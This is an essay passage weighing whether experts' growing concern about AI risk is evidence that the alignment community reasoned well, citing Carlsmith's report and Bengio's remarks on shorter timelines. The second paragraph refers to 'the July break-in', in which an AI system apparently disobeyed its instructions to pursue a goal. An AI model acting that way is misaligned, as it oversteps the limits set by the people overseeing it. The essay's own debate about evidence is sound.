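Whether outside experts' growing worry is evidence of good reasoning by the alignment community depends on why they became more worried. If an engineer reads Carlsmith's report and accepts a premise she used to reject, her change of mind is evidence that he reasoned well. Yoshua Bengio has given a different kind of reason. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people had expected AI in decades or centuries, but that it might arrive in a few years. An expert who worries more for that reason has learned something about the technology, and may still think the older arguments about fixed objectives and sudden jumps were poor.

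The alignment community deserves more credit when experts respond to behaviour that they had thought unlikely but the community had predicted. The July break-in is an example for anyone who used to doubt that a system would disobey its instructions to pursue a harmless goal. But an observer who has already taken the break-in into account shouldn't count the experts' alarm about it as further evidence, unless the experts understand its significance better than she does.

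A few years ago, defenders of the AI risk argument could cite experts' poor forecasts and lack of engagement as reasons to discount their scepticism. If those defenders now cite the same profession's concern as support, they need to explain why its members have become better judges. More experts may have studied the arguments since then, but the published surveys don't show whether their higher estimates came from doing so or from following the news.
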